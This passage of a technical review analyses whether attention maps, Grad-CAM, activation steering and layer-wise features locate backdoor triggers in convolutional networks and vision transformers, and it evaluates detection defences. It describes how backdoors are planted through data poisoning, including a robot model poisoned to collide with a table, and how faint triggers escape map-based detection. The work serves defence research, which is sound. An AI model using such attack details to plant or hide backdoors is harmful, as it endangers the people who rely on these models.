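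Nwadike and colleagues suggested that a trigger of a few pixels is a low-level feature, which earlier layers may detect better. This is a conjecture, and their choice of layer counts against it. They picked layer 207 because its feature maps have the same dimensions as those of the final layer. Feature maps in a DenseNet never get larger again after shrinking, so layer 207 must come after the last reduction. This places it in the last group of layers, comparable to a point inside the third group of WRN-16-1, and its features are unlikely to be low-level.

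The equal grid sizes also mean that a finer grid can't explain the finer focus. A smaller receptive field might, because the trigger's influence has had fewer layers in which to spread to neighbouring cells. With only one image, the result could also be due to chance. The trigger's position makes the result harder to interpret, because the breastbone lies between the lungs and even a small shift in a coarse map could move the focus from one to the other.

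The result is compatible with the finding of Selvaraju and colleagues that Grad-CAM locates objects less well in shallower layers. A layer has to combine information from a large area to recognise a dog or a lung, but not to recognise a patch of a few pixels.

### Why depth changes the map of a small patch

The first filters of a trained convolutional network respond mostly to edges and patches of colour. The checkerboard used by Li and colleagues is full of edges, and its neighbouring squares differ by 127 of 255 brightness levels, about half the full range. If a filter responds in proportion to the difference between neighbouring pixels, and a frog differs from its background by an eighth of the range, the frog's outline produces a quarter of the response that the checkerboard does. The attention map squares these responses, so the outline appears a sixteenth as bright as the checkerboard.

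Contrast alone can make the trigger stand out in an attention map, even if the network has no backdoor. If 100 cells of the 32 by 32 grid lie on the outline and have the value 1, the nine trigger cells have the value 16, and all other cells are 0, the trigger's share of the map's total is 144/244, or 59%. In a flat map it would be 0.9%. Real maps from the first group of WRN-16-1 are more complex than this example, because that group ends after five convolutional layers.

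The trigger can affect a larger share of the grid in deeper layers. Given the receptive fields of WRN-16-1, the nine pixels in the corner can affect at most 64 of the 1,024 cells (6%) at the end of the first group, 49 of 256 (19%) at the end of the second, and 49 of 64 (77%) at the end of the third. Their influence weakens with distance from the corner, so a bright spot can stay there throughout the network, although by the third group it could also have spread over most of the map.

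The final averaging over all 64 cells is another reason a small trigger is bright in the third group. A frog that raises one channel to a value of 1 in each of 16 cells adds 0.25 to that channel's average. A trigger that excites only one cell has to raise another channel to 16 there to add the same amount. After squaring, the trigger's cell has a value of 256 and the frog's cells add up to 16, so the trigger's share of the total is 94%. If the trigger's response were spread over four cells, a value of 4 in each would be enough, and its share would still be 80%.

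This arithmetic describes what could happen, and none of these studies measured it. The network could also weight the trigger's channel more heavily in the target score, so a weaker response would suffice. Still, the argument implies that a bright corner may have different causes at different depths. Ordinary edge filters could produce it in the first group, while in the third it could be the strong response that a tiny patch needs to outweigh the rest of the image.

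### Contrast or backdoor?

The shallow attention map from Li and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor changed how the first group of layers responds to the trigger. A clean WRN-16-1 might produce a similar map when shown the same checkerboard, and they didn't describe a control that tested this.

Contrast explains the third group's map less easily, because a strong response to the corner checkerboard would have to persist through 13 convolutional layers. The checkerboard never appears in clean training images, so training on them neither rewards a network for carrying that response forward nor penalizes it for doing so. Only a map from a clean network could show how much of the brightness comes from the backdoor.

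Li and colleagues also trained networks that would allow a different test. They placed a black-and-white square in the centre of the image and multiplied its pixel values by 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The contrast within the square was five times lower at the faintest setting than at the strongest, but the ASR was between 99.85% and 100% at all four. If the first group's map dimmed in step with the contrast while the ASR stayed the same, the map would be tracking the contrast. The test would need images with dark centres, because a darkened square stands out against a bright background. Li and colleagues reported the ASR and accuracy of these networks, but no maps.

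Xu and colleagues also changed the activity they had mapped. In the last convolutional layer of their backdoored AlexNet, they removed the channels whose activity rose above a threshold. The ASR fell from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell only from 96.91% to 95.21%. The strong activity in these channels therefore causes some of the wrong answers, but not all, since the attack still worked on almost half of the triggered images. A lower threshold reduced the ASR to 42.99% but lowered accuracy by another four points.

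The same experiment would be less informative in a shallow layer. All information about the trigger passes through the network's first layers, so deleting the trigger's activity there would stop the attack even if the filters were identical to those of a clean network. Covering the sticker on the stop sign would have the same effect. Success would show that the shallow response is necessary for the attack, but not that the backdoor had changed the shallow layers.

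Neither a bright nor a dark attention map shows conclusively whether a network has a backdoor. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM maps at four depths of ResNet-18 are similar with and without a trigger designed to be very faint.

### Four architectures beside clean networks

Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels and put a black square in the top left corner of 2% of the training images. Each side of the square was 8% of the image's width, or about 10 pixels. For each architecture, they ran a clean image and a triggered image through both a clean network and a backdoored one, and made attention maps for the true label and the target label. The maps cover every combination in the four-way comparison, but only as pictures.

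The clean GoogLeNet's attention map highlighted the centre and centre right of the image, with or without the square. The backdoored GoogLeNet's map was similar on the clean image but shifted towards the square when it was present. ResNet-152 and VGG-19 showed the same pattern more clearly. AlexNet's maps covered the whole image, and the backdoored network's map did not single out the square.

The clean networks' Grad-CAM maps at the last layer stayed steady, which suggests that the square's contrast alone does not attract them. Xu and colleagues found the same with a clean AlexNet. However, contrast could still have caused the bright activation maps of Li and colleagues, because Grad-CAM hides activity that does not raise the chosen class's score.

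This gap between the two kinds of map is especially important because of how Abad and colleagues trained their networks. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet. In GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, they kept the convolutional filters fixed and trained only the last fully connected layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. The clean and backdoored versions of each of these networks therefore had the same filters. A filter that responds to the edge of a black square is present in both versions, though they may scale its output differently.

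The backdoor must then lie in this rescaling and in the weights of the last layer. Grad-CAM uses both, but an activation map leaves out the last layer. The activation map might therefore be bright over the square in both networks, while Grad-CAM is bright there only in the backdoored one. This is a prediction, because Abad and colleagues did not draw activation maps for both networks. Doing so would be a simple way to show how much of an activation map's brightness a clean network can produce.

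AlexNet needed different treatment because training only its last layer gave an ASR close to 0%. Abad and colleagues therefore retrained all three of its fully connected layers, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they also retrained some convolutional layers. Even then, the attack seldom reached a high ASR, and they attribute AlexNet's spread-out maps to this.

That explanation is plausible but untested. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a square of the same size in the bottom right corner can reach a high ASR on AlexNet, and it describes the setting used for the maps as a successful attack. To test the explanation, each map would need to be reported with its network's ASR and the network's prediction for that image, because a map that doesn't highlight the trigger is unsurprising if the trigger didn't change the prediction.

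AlexNet's architecture alone is unlikely to explain the maps, because the maps from Xu and colleagues' backdoored AlexNet, on which the attack usually worked, highlighted the trigger. The two studies also used different images and trained their networks differently, so comparing them doesn't show that the strength of the attack caused the difference in the maps.

Lin and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM located the trigger in AlexNet, using only images on which the trigger had worked. With triggers of 20, 40 and 60 pixels a side in the corner, the average overlap between the Grad-CAM rectangle and the trigger was 0.35, 0.40 and 0.18. Restoring the original pixels inside the rectangle brought back the correct label for between 49% and 63% of the images. The maps therefore covered enough of the trigger to undo the attack in roughly half of the cases, a result between the sharp focus in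 Xu and colleagues' pictures and the complete lack of focus that Abad and colleagues saw.

The two studies also seem to disagree about VGG. Abad and colleagues saw the map of VGG-19 turn clearly towards the trigger, but Lin and colleagues measured overlaps of only 0.17 to 0.26 for VGG-16 with triggers in the corner. They explain that Grad-CAM highlighted a small region inside the trigger on VGG-16 and AlexNet, and restoring that region often left the wrong label in place. Both observations can be correct, because a bright spot on part of the trigger looks convincing but has a low overlap score and misses many of the pixels that cause the wrong answer.

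### Where the target class takes shape

A map shows where a layer is active, but not whether the layer's features for a triggered frog already resemble those of the target class. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) studied this in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, using all of a layer's channel values as its features. At each layer, they averaged the features of clean images from the target class and measured how closely the features of other images pointed in the same direction as this average. They compared clean images of the target class with triggered images, keeping only those that the network assigned to the target label.

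The experiments covered six attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, using the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. The gap between clean and triggered images widened with depth until it peaked at a layer in the second half of the network. There, the clean images had begun to resemble the target class, but the triggered images had not. The triggered images came to resemble it in later layers, and for a 2 by 2 square trigger the two groups were similar by the last layer before the classifier.

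Jebreel and colleagues interpret the late catching-up as the point where the trigger is activated. The gap held for individual images as well as on average. A detector based on three neighbouring layers near the gap's peak caught 98.09% of triggered CIFAR-10 images across the six attacks and wrongly flagged 1.34% of clean ones.

Their measurements support the idea that class information forms late. A triggered frog can excite edge filters in the first layers without its features yet resembling those of the target class. But the gap does not show where the trigger first makes a difference, because clean frogs would also be far from the target class in the middle of the network. The measurements do not compare the same frogs with and without the trigger at each layer, which would show where their features first differ. A clean network would again be needed to tell how much of that difference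 comes from the patch's appearance.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also compares triggered images with clean images of the target class. For most of the attacks it tested, the two groups' features were less alike in the 13th and 17th layers than in earlier ones. The exceptions were IAD, whose trigger changes from image to image, and Bpp, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image. This matches the early part of the pattern Jebreel and colleagues found, but not the end, where the triggered images catch up. Triggered and clean images can still receive the same label, because a class score is a weighted sum and different features can produce the same total. The backdoor may let the trigger produce the target label through different features, without making the image's features resemble those of a real member of the class.

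Other studies also found strong differences in deep layers. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images at the 12th layer of ResNet-18. The 1% of neurons that mattered most for the triggered images were far more active on those images than on clean ones. Part of this gap exists because the researchers chose the neurons for their importance on triggered images. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports marked differences between a backdoored and a clean network around the 45th layer.

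*BeniFul* (2024) used a different control, a patch that the network had never learned as a trigger. The network was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, and its real trigger was a slight warp of the whole image. In a middle layer, the features of a warped image differed from those of a clean image and from those of an image with the patch, so the network did not respond to every kind of tampering in the same way. However, a warp and a patch change the image differently, so a network without a backdoor might also separate them.

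### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures a map's focus on the trigger at several depths of a convolutional network, though a single search of one server can easily miss such a study. The nearest result is the feature comparison in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, but that comparison does not locate the response in the image.

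Recent papers still use maps to compare types of trigger. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to traffic signs and to photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The maps focused on the object in clean images, but in images with one or more triggers they either concentrated around the patches or scattered. Both outcomes count as signs of a trigger, so the pattern is hard to test without a score and a set of clean images that contain other conspicuous objects.

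*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) used LayerCAM to make attention maps of a ResNet-18 backdoored with several triggers on CIFAR-10. The size and shape of the bright area varied with the trigger, and some triggers produced a more concentrated area than others. LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, gives each position its own weight instead of using one weight per channel. This avoids the averaging that makes shallow Grad-CAM maps unreliable, so LayerCAM would be a better choice for measuring the trigger share from the first group to the last.

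## What shallow and deep layers show in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, any patch can pass information to any other from the first layer on, so attention could shift to a trigger at any depth. In *When Attention Betrays*, a robotics study from February 2026, attention maps from the shallow layers looked much the same for clean and triggered images. In the deeper layers, attention moved from the objects in the robot's task to the trigger. *When Attention Betrays* describes this shift as the main reason the attack succeeds so often while hardly affecting the robot's behaviour on clean images.

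### The evidence for a late shift

The study covers two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers poisoned 30% of the training data by adding a trigger object (a red bottle cap, a round block or a checkerboard) and replacing the correct movement with a dangerous one, such as colliding with a table.

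The layer-by-layer evidence is a single figure of heatmaps from a vision transformer. The paper doesn't state how many images the maps represent, which of the two robot models they come from, or where the shallow layers end. It also doesn't report the share of attention that falls on the trigger in any layer, so readers can't tell how much attention to the trigger grew.

Two other studies have similar findings. When Huang and colleagues averaged their attention scores over all clean and triggered images, the scores tended to peak in the deeper layers. In *PurMM*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy in multimodal language models. *PurMM* shares an author with *When Attention Betrays*, so the findings of those two papers aren't fully independent.

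The architecture explains part of the pattern. The CLS token starts with the same values for every image, so its first-layer query is always the same, and each patch's key in that layer depends only on that patch. If the trigger covers one patch of 196, the other 195 keys are identical with and without it. The first layer's CLS map can therefore change only at the trigger's patch, apart from a rescaling of the rest. From the second layer on, the CLS token's query depends on information it received in earlier layers, so a small early difference can grow from layer to layer. The shift doesn't have to come late, however, because training could give the trigger's patch a key that matches the CLS token's query so well that the patch gets high attention in the first layer.

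### How Bera uses deep-layer attention

*When Attention Betrays* bases a defence on the shift in late layers. The defence, Bera (short for "backdoor erasure"), leaves the robot model unchanged and cleans each camera image in three steps.

In the first step, Bera looks for unusual tokens in the last layer of the image encoder. It needs a reference collection, which the researchers took from about a fifth of the episodes in which the robot had done its task correctly. From the tokens of these episodes they computed an average μ and a table Σ of how the tokens' values vary together. The distance of a new token b from this reference is:

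```
s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)
```

The formula measures distance in units of the usual spread, so a small deviation produces a large distance if clean tokens vary little in that direction. Bera marks every token whose distance exceeds a threshold.

The second step uses attention from the middle layer to the last. At each of these layers, Bera averages the attention weights over the heads and computes the average weight each image token receives from all tokens. A CLS map shows only the weight each image token receives from the CLS token. Bera sorts the averages into six groups by fitting bell curves, keeps the group with the highest mean, and pools these groups across the layers. A token counts as suspect only if both steps select it.

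The researchers chose six groups because the robot arm has six degrees of freedom, which has no obvious connection with patterns of attention. Choosing the brightest group also has little to do with backdoors. One group always has the highest average, so the second step selects tokens even in clean images, and detecting whether anything is wrong depends on the first step.

In the third step, Bera blanks out the suspect tokens, and a decoder trained to fill gaps in images reconstructs the picture. The robot model then takes the reconstructed picture as input.

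The researchers tested Bera with a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view, on four tasks with 30 trials each. Bera reduced the attack's successes from 27 to 29 of the 30 trials, depending on the task and model, to between one and four. The robots' success on clean trials fell by at most one trial in 30. On triggered trials with Bera, DexGraspVLA carried out the intended action 74.17% of the time on average and the attacker's action 8.33% of the time. In the remaining trials, roughly one in six, it did neither. With the best rival defence, it carried out the intended action 34.17% of the time.

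To find out how much each step contributed, the researchers replaced either the search for unusual tokens or the attention step with a random choice of 10% of the tokens. They replaced the third step, reconstructing the image, with setting the suspect tokens to zero. They scored each version by averaging the clean success rate and the share of triggered trials in which the attack failed. The full method scored 87.51 on DexGraspVLA, compared with 78.75 without the attention step, 68.33 without the reconstruction, and 57.50 without the search for unusual tokens. Attention therefore helped to locate the trigger, but the tokens' contents helped far more.

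Bera's results provide little evidence about depth, because the paper doesn't report a version that used attention from the shallow layers. If that version located the trigger just as well, the late shift would be less important than the heatmaps suggest. The red bottle cap was harder to remove than the other two triggers, which the researchers attribute to its fitting naturally into the scene.

### Backdoor directions

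An attention map alone doesn't show whether attention to the trigger affects the prediction. Karayalçin and colleagues changed the activations and weights of backdoored transformers and observed how the prediction changed. They used published copies of the 12-layer Base model, backdoored with seven attacks across the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet datasets. Their method requires the trigger, so they present it as a research tool, not a defence.

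They began by computing a backdoor direction r at each layer l, which is the average difference that the trigger makes:

```
r_l = average over many images of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)
```

Averaging tends to cancel out the trigger effects that vary from image to image, leaving the consistent ones. One version of the direction covers only the CLS token, a list of 768 numbers in the Base model. The other concatenates the CLS token and all 196 patch tokens into a list of 151,296 numbers, so it also records where in the image the trigger has its effect.

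Steering means adding the direction to a clean image's activations while the network is running, or subtracting it from a triggered image's. If a token consisted of two numbers and the trigger raised the second by 4 on average, steering a clean image would turn a token of (2, 1) into (2, 5). If the network then gives a clean image of a frog the target label, the direction alone is enough to set off the backdoor.

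Weight orthogonalisation changes the network permanently, so that its layers can no longer write anything along the direction. For a weight matrix W and a direction r rescaled to length 1:

```
W_new = W − r rᵀ W
```

In the two-number example, r is (0, 1), so a layer that used to add (3, 4) to a token now adds (3, 0). Karayalçin and colleagues made this change in the step that turns patches into tokens and in the output weights of every attention layer and every small network between attention layers. For each backdoored network, they used a single direction, taken from the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer.

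The results cover the 33 networks that had an ASR of at least 90% to begin with:

| Image collection | Networks | ASR before | ASR after orthogonalisation | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

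Most of the remaining 6.7% comes from one attack, a blended pattern on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training images poisoned, orthogonalisation reduced its ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%.

Steering was less reliable. Adding the all-token direction gave 93.7% of clean images the target label, but adding the CLS direction gave it to only 67.6%. Subtracting these directions restored the correct label for 53.8% and 21.3% of triggered images, respectively. Karayalçin and colleagues note that steering is sensitive to its settings, which they did not tune.

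It is less certain that the direction represents only the trigger. By the last layers, the network is about to predict the target class, so a triggered image's CLS token also holds evidence for that class, and the average difference includes it. Removing the direction could therefore damage the network's ability to recognise real members of the class. The paper's appendix gives recall figures for a single class, presumably the target. For a patch trigger called TrojanNN on CIFAR-100, with 5% poisoning, orthogonalisation lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 0%, but recall fell from 90% to 0%, apparently because the network had stopped giving that label to any image. Overall clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because the class makes up 1% of the test images. On Tiny ImageNet, with 10% poisoning, recall for the same attack fell only from 92% to 88%, so the damage varies widely between networks.

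### The depth at which the trigger takes effect

Orthogonalisation changes all the layers at once, so it can't show where the trigger takes effect. Steering one layer at a time can show this, and Karayalçin and colleagues found that the layer depends on which tokens they steered.

For static triggers, which are the same in every image, steering all the tokens worked from the earliest layers. A transformer turns each patch into a token by a fixed weighted sum of its pixels. Adding the average difference right after this step therefore has the same effect as adding the trigger to the image and subtracting the average of the pixels it would have covered. One would expect a network with a working backdoor to then output the target label. This result does not show that the first layers have learned anything about the trigger, since the tokens of a clean network would also contain it.

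Steering only the CLS token generally had no effect in the early layers. The effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, and where this rise began depended on the attack. For SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, it began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets. The curves of effect by layer looked similar whether the attacker had poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images.

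The rise came earlier for the stealthier triggers (SSBA, the warping attack WaNet, and BPP, which reduces the number of colours) than for static ones. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each token can detect a faint distortion alone, whereas a static pattern looks different at each position, so the network needs a separate detector for each part of it. They found the same order in DeiT-S, a smaller transformer. Steering the CLS token worked only in the last few layers with a static patch, but started working around the middle with WaNet. Swin-S, which has no CLS token, gave similar results when they steered the average of all its tokens.

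A separate experiment gives a second estimate of the depth for WaNet. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for tiny changes to clean images that would make a backdoored network misclassify them. They then compared the resulting change in the CLS token with the backdoor direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the changes led the network to give 128 of 3,200 images WaNet's target label. For these images, the average similarity rose from 0.08 at layer 5 to 0.68 at layer 6, so the changes had apparently set off the backdoor without the warp.

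With a BadNets patch, the similarity for such images stayed near zero through the middle of the network and reached 0.29 only at layer 11. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of this late similarity to the network predicting the target class. Some of the effect of late CLS steering with a static patch may likewise come from directly adding evidence for the target class.

### Information and attention

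Steering can reveal a trigger that attention maps do not show, because the two methods measure different things. In the early layers, the tokens of the trigger's patches already contain all the information needed to produce the target label, but the CLS token has not yet used it. A CLS map from one of these layers can therefore look normal even when the backdoor is fully effective, so a defender who checks only shallow maps could miss it.

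This fits the late shift in attention. The CLS token can get information about the trigger only through attention, so some head must attend to a token that holds that information. If this happens over two or three layers in the middle or later part of the network, attention to the trigger should increase around those layers.

The attention weight on the trigger's patch need not increase by much, though, because what a head adds to the CLS token depends on the patches' contents as well as on the weights. Suppose one head gives the trigger's patch 2% of its weight, and the patch's content measures 50 along the backdoor direction while every other patch's measures 0. The head adds 1 to the CLS token along that direction. A second head gives the trigger's patch 40% of its weight, but the content it reads out measures only 1, so it adds 0.4. On an attention map, the second head appears to focus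 on the trigger and the first looks unremarkable, although the first does more to set off the backdoor.

The CLS token can also pick up part of a trigger indirectly, through another token. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes a language model with a two-token trigger, "u" and "##w". In the first three layers, "u" attended to "##w". From the seventh layer to the twelfth, the CLS token attended strongly to "u", but in most maps it paid little attention to "##w". A map of the CLS token's attention alone would therefore have missed the attention between the two trigger tokens in the shallow layers. In an image, information from a patch trigger that spans several tokens could be combined in the same way, and the CLS map might then highlight only one part of the trigger.

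It is unclear whether the late shift in the robot models is the same event as the rise in CLS steering. The main text of the steering study contains no attention maps, and *When Attention Betrays* contains no steering, so nobody has compared the timing of the two in one network. The robot models also use the image differently. Their language part receives the image tokens themselves, so the trigger can affect the robot's movements without passing through a CLS token. The robot study used visible objects as triggers, so its maps can't show whether attention shifts earlier for a warp, as the steering results would suggest.

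The attack might not need the late attention. If the CLS token's residual stream already carries the trigger's information, further attention to the trigger may be a by-product. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* takes the opposite view for multimodal models, arguing that the trigger works by drawing attention away from the text. One could test whether the late attention matters in an image classifier by blocking the CLS token's attention to the trigger's patches in a few layers at a time. If blocking layers 9 to 12 left the ASR unchanged but blocking layers 5 to 8 reduced it to zero, the attack would not depend on the attention that makes the trigger bright in the last map.

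A trigger can draw attention even when the layers that compute attention contain no backdoor. Huang and colleagues' detector also flags images from TrojViT, an attack that alters only the final classification step and leaves the encoder unchanged. TrojViT's trigger consists of specially optimised patches, which evidently disturb the unmodified encoder's attention. Less carefully designed triggers may not do this, so attention maps from a clean network would be needed to show whether a plain sticker does.

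### Transformers beside convolutional networks

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) report in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* that maps highlight the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. They used ImageNet and a clean-label attack with a hidden trigger, a 30 by 30 pixel patch that never appears in the training images. Instead, the attacker slightly alters images of the target class so that a network represents them almost the same way as images with the trigger.

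They made Grad-CAM maps for the convolutional networks. For the transformers they used gradient rollout, a version of attention rollout that also accounts for how attention affects a class's score. To quantify the maps, they covered the region with the strongest response, reran the network and recorded the ASR. They averaged the results over ten pairs of source and target classes, where images from the source class receive the trigger.

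| Network | ASR before covering | ASR after covering | Clean accuracy on source class before | Clean accuracy on source class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.4% | 58.8% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 74.0% | 60.6% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

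In the first three networks, all convolutional, covering the highlighted region did almost nothing to stop the attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 to 13 points. The cover evidently hid part of the object more often than the trigger. In ViT-Base, covering the region stopped almost three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded without it. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) had already reported the same contrast with the same attack, but the two papers are so similar in wording and method that they hardly count as separate evidence.

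Subramanya and colleagues' comparison can't establish that the highlighting is an inherent property of transformers, as they claim, because they changed both the kind of network and the kind of map. Gradient rollout combines all the layers at full resolution, while Grad-CAM uses a single coarse grid near the output. Covering the highlighted region also worked on PatchConv, a largely convolutional network with an attention block in place of the final averaging. This suggests that the last step, in which the network gathers information from the whole image, matters more than the layers before it.

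Maps of convolutional networks can also locate the trigger. Lin and colleagues used Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and could restore the correct label of every image with a 20 by 20 pixel trigger. Their networks were trained on images containing the trigger, and Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that maps work on convolutional networks under those conditions. The contrast in the table may therefore hold only for hidden triggers.

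Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer on the poisoned images and kept the earlier layers fixed, so for any given image the backdoored transformer has exactly the same attention weights as the clean one. The trigger's brightness on the rollout map must therefore come from attention that the clean network would also give it, combined with how the new final layer uses the resulting features. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of triggered images without changing any attention weights, which shows that a backdoor can work without teaching the network to look at the trigger.

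For WaNet, the maps were much less useful. Covering the highlighted region lowered ViT-Base's ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%, while covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%, so only 3.6 points of the drop are due to the map. A rectangle can hide only a small part of a spread-out trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the map had found the parts that matter most.

Subramanya and colleagues also tested whether backdoors depend on self-attention. They built a version of a small transformer, ViT-Small, that mixes patches using the same fixed weights for every image. Its average ASR over three attacks was 37.40%, compared with 50.86% for the standard version. This supports the idea that self-attention makes it easier for a few patches to dominate the output. But the altered network was also a worse classifier, with a clean accuracy of 72.65% instead of 78.19%, and weaker features could explain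 some of the difference in ASR. The BadNets attack still reached an ASR of 54.40% without self-attention.

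## Using maps to flag triggered images and backdoored networks

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of a map falls on it, so they have to look for some other abnormality in the map. Guo and colleagues classify defences by whether they examine incoming images, the trained network or the training images. Flagging a network before use differs from flagging an incoming image because the defender has only clean images to map. The evidence that maps help is much stronger for flagging incoming images.

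### Pasting the bright region onto other images

*SentiNet* (2018), an early method for flagging images, uses a map only to find a connected region that strongly affects the network's output. According to Rong and colleagues, the map comes from Grad-CAM. The method then pastes that region onto many clean images and counts how often the network misclassifies them. A checkerboard cut from a triggered frog image would make the network classify pictures of lorries and ships as class 0, while a frog's head pasted in the corner of a lorry picture would usually leave the lorry recognisable. A large region could also cause errors by covering the lorry, and pasting a neutral patch of the same size can check for this.

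The verdict depends on the pasting test, so a bright but harmless region in the map need not cause a false alarm. A map that misses the trigger is a bigger problem, because the trigger is then never tested. A trigger spread across the image has no region to cut out. The test also responds to any small pattern that fools the network on many images, including patterns that an attacker has computed for a clean network. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the image is malicious, but not that the network has a backdoor.

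### Masking the image step by step

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that also applies to spread-out triggers. They argue that an active trigger takes nearly all of the network's attention, so the rest of the image hardly matters. Covering enough of the trigger makes attention return suddenly to the object.

BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 squares and masks them one after another in random order until three quarters are masked. At every step, the network's encoder turns the masked image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The embedding should change gradually for a clean image, but for a triggered image it should barely change at first and then jump when the trigger stops working. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, using the distances among the first five to decide how close two embeddings must be to belong together.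 BackdoorIDS flags the image if the algorithm finds more than one group.

In five tests, BackdoorIDS caught between 82.75% and 97.00% of triggered images, but it also flagged between 17.38% and 28.38% of clean ones. Its detection rate was lowest for DRUPE, an attack that makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. It missed 109 of 632 triggered images in that test, though the backdoor worked on only 49% of those 109, compared with 90% of the images BackdoorIDS caught. The false alarms did more damage, reducing clean accuracy from 74.99% to 55.95% if every flagged clean image counts as an error.

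A clean image may also produce a jump, for example when the mask covers the last visible part of a small bird. This could explain some of the false alarms. Huang and colleagues used attention maps to motivate BackdoorIDS, but the method uses only embeddings, so its detection rate doesn't confirm that attention moves the way they describe.

### DetectViT: comparing the attention heads

The same group's later method, DetectViT, uses only the self-attention maps that a vision transformer already computes. Unlike Bera, it doesn't try to clean the image. Huang and colleagues calculate two scores from the CLS token's maps, one map for each head in each layer.

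The consistency score measures how similar the heads' maps are. If a_g and a_h are the maps of heads g and h in the same layer, their similarity is:

```
similarity(g, h) = (a_g · a_h) / (‖a_g‖ × ‖a_h‖)
consistency of a layer = average similarity over all pairs of heads
```

A layer with 12 heads has 66 pairs of heads. Suppose an image has four patches, and two heads give them the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Their similarity is 0.31, because the heads put most of their weight on different patches. If a trigger in the fourth patch changes the weights to (0.2, 0.05, 0.05, 0.7) and (0.05, 0.2, 0.05, 0.7), the similarity rises to 0.96.

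The second score measures whether some heads are much more focused than others. It uses the entropy of each head's map, which is low for a concentrated map:

```
entropy variance of a layer = average over heads of (entropy of head − mean entropy)²
```

DetectViT calculates both quantities for every layer and uses the highest value of each as a score. To set the thresholds, Huang and colleagues calculate both scores for 64 or 128 images that they presume to be clean. These images may come from an unrelated collection. Each threshold is that score's average across the images plus three standard deviations. DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

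A conspicuous patch gives all the heads the same strong feature to respond to. If most of them put their weight on it, their maps become similar and the consistency score rises. A faint pattern over the whole image gives the heads no single place to converge. According to Huang and colleagues, some heads then attend to nearly all of the pattern, while others focus on its most visible parts. The maps remain different, but their entropies spread out, so the entropy variance rises.

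The measurements support this explanation, although the gap between triggered and clean images is smaller than it implies. Huang and colleagues averaged the scores over all images at each layer and compared the peaks. For three attacks with patch triggers, the peak consistency was 1.000, 0.982 and 0.998 on triggered images, and 0.840, 0.932 and 0.878 on clean ones. So the heads also agree closely at some layer on clean images. High consistency also doesn't necessarily mean that the heads focus on one spot, because two completely flat maps have a similarity of 1.

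For an attack with a spread-out trigger, the variance in entropy across heads peaked at 2.259 on triggered images and 1.037 on clean ones. If half the heads had one entropy and half another, these variances would put the two groups 3.0 apart on triggered images and 2.0 apart on clean ones. If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, the broad heads would then cover about 20 times as many patches as the focused heads on triggered images, and about 8 times as many on clean ones. Heads differ widely even without a trigger, and the trigger increases the difference.

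The type of trigger doesn't fully determine which score rises. DRUPE uses a patch, but DetectViT detected it almost entirely through the entropy variance. A patch that draws the attention of some heads but not others would have this effect.

### Detection and false alarms

Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT mainly on four attacks, adding each attack's trigger to 5% of the test images. BadViT puts one optimised patch in the top left corner, and TrojViT places several patches where they most disturb each image. BadCLIP puts a 32 by 32 pixel patch in the centre and attacks CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. BadVision covers the whole image with an optimised pattern and attacks the image encoder of LLaVA, a multimodal model that can write captions.

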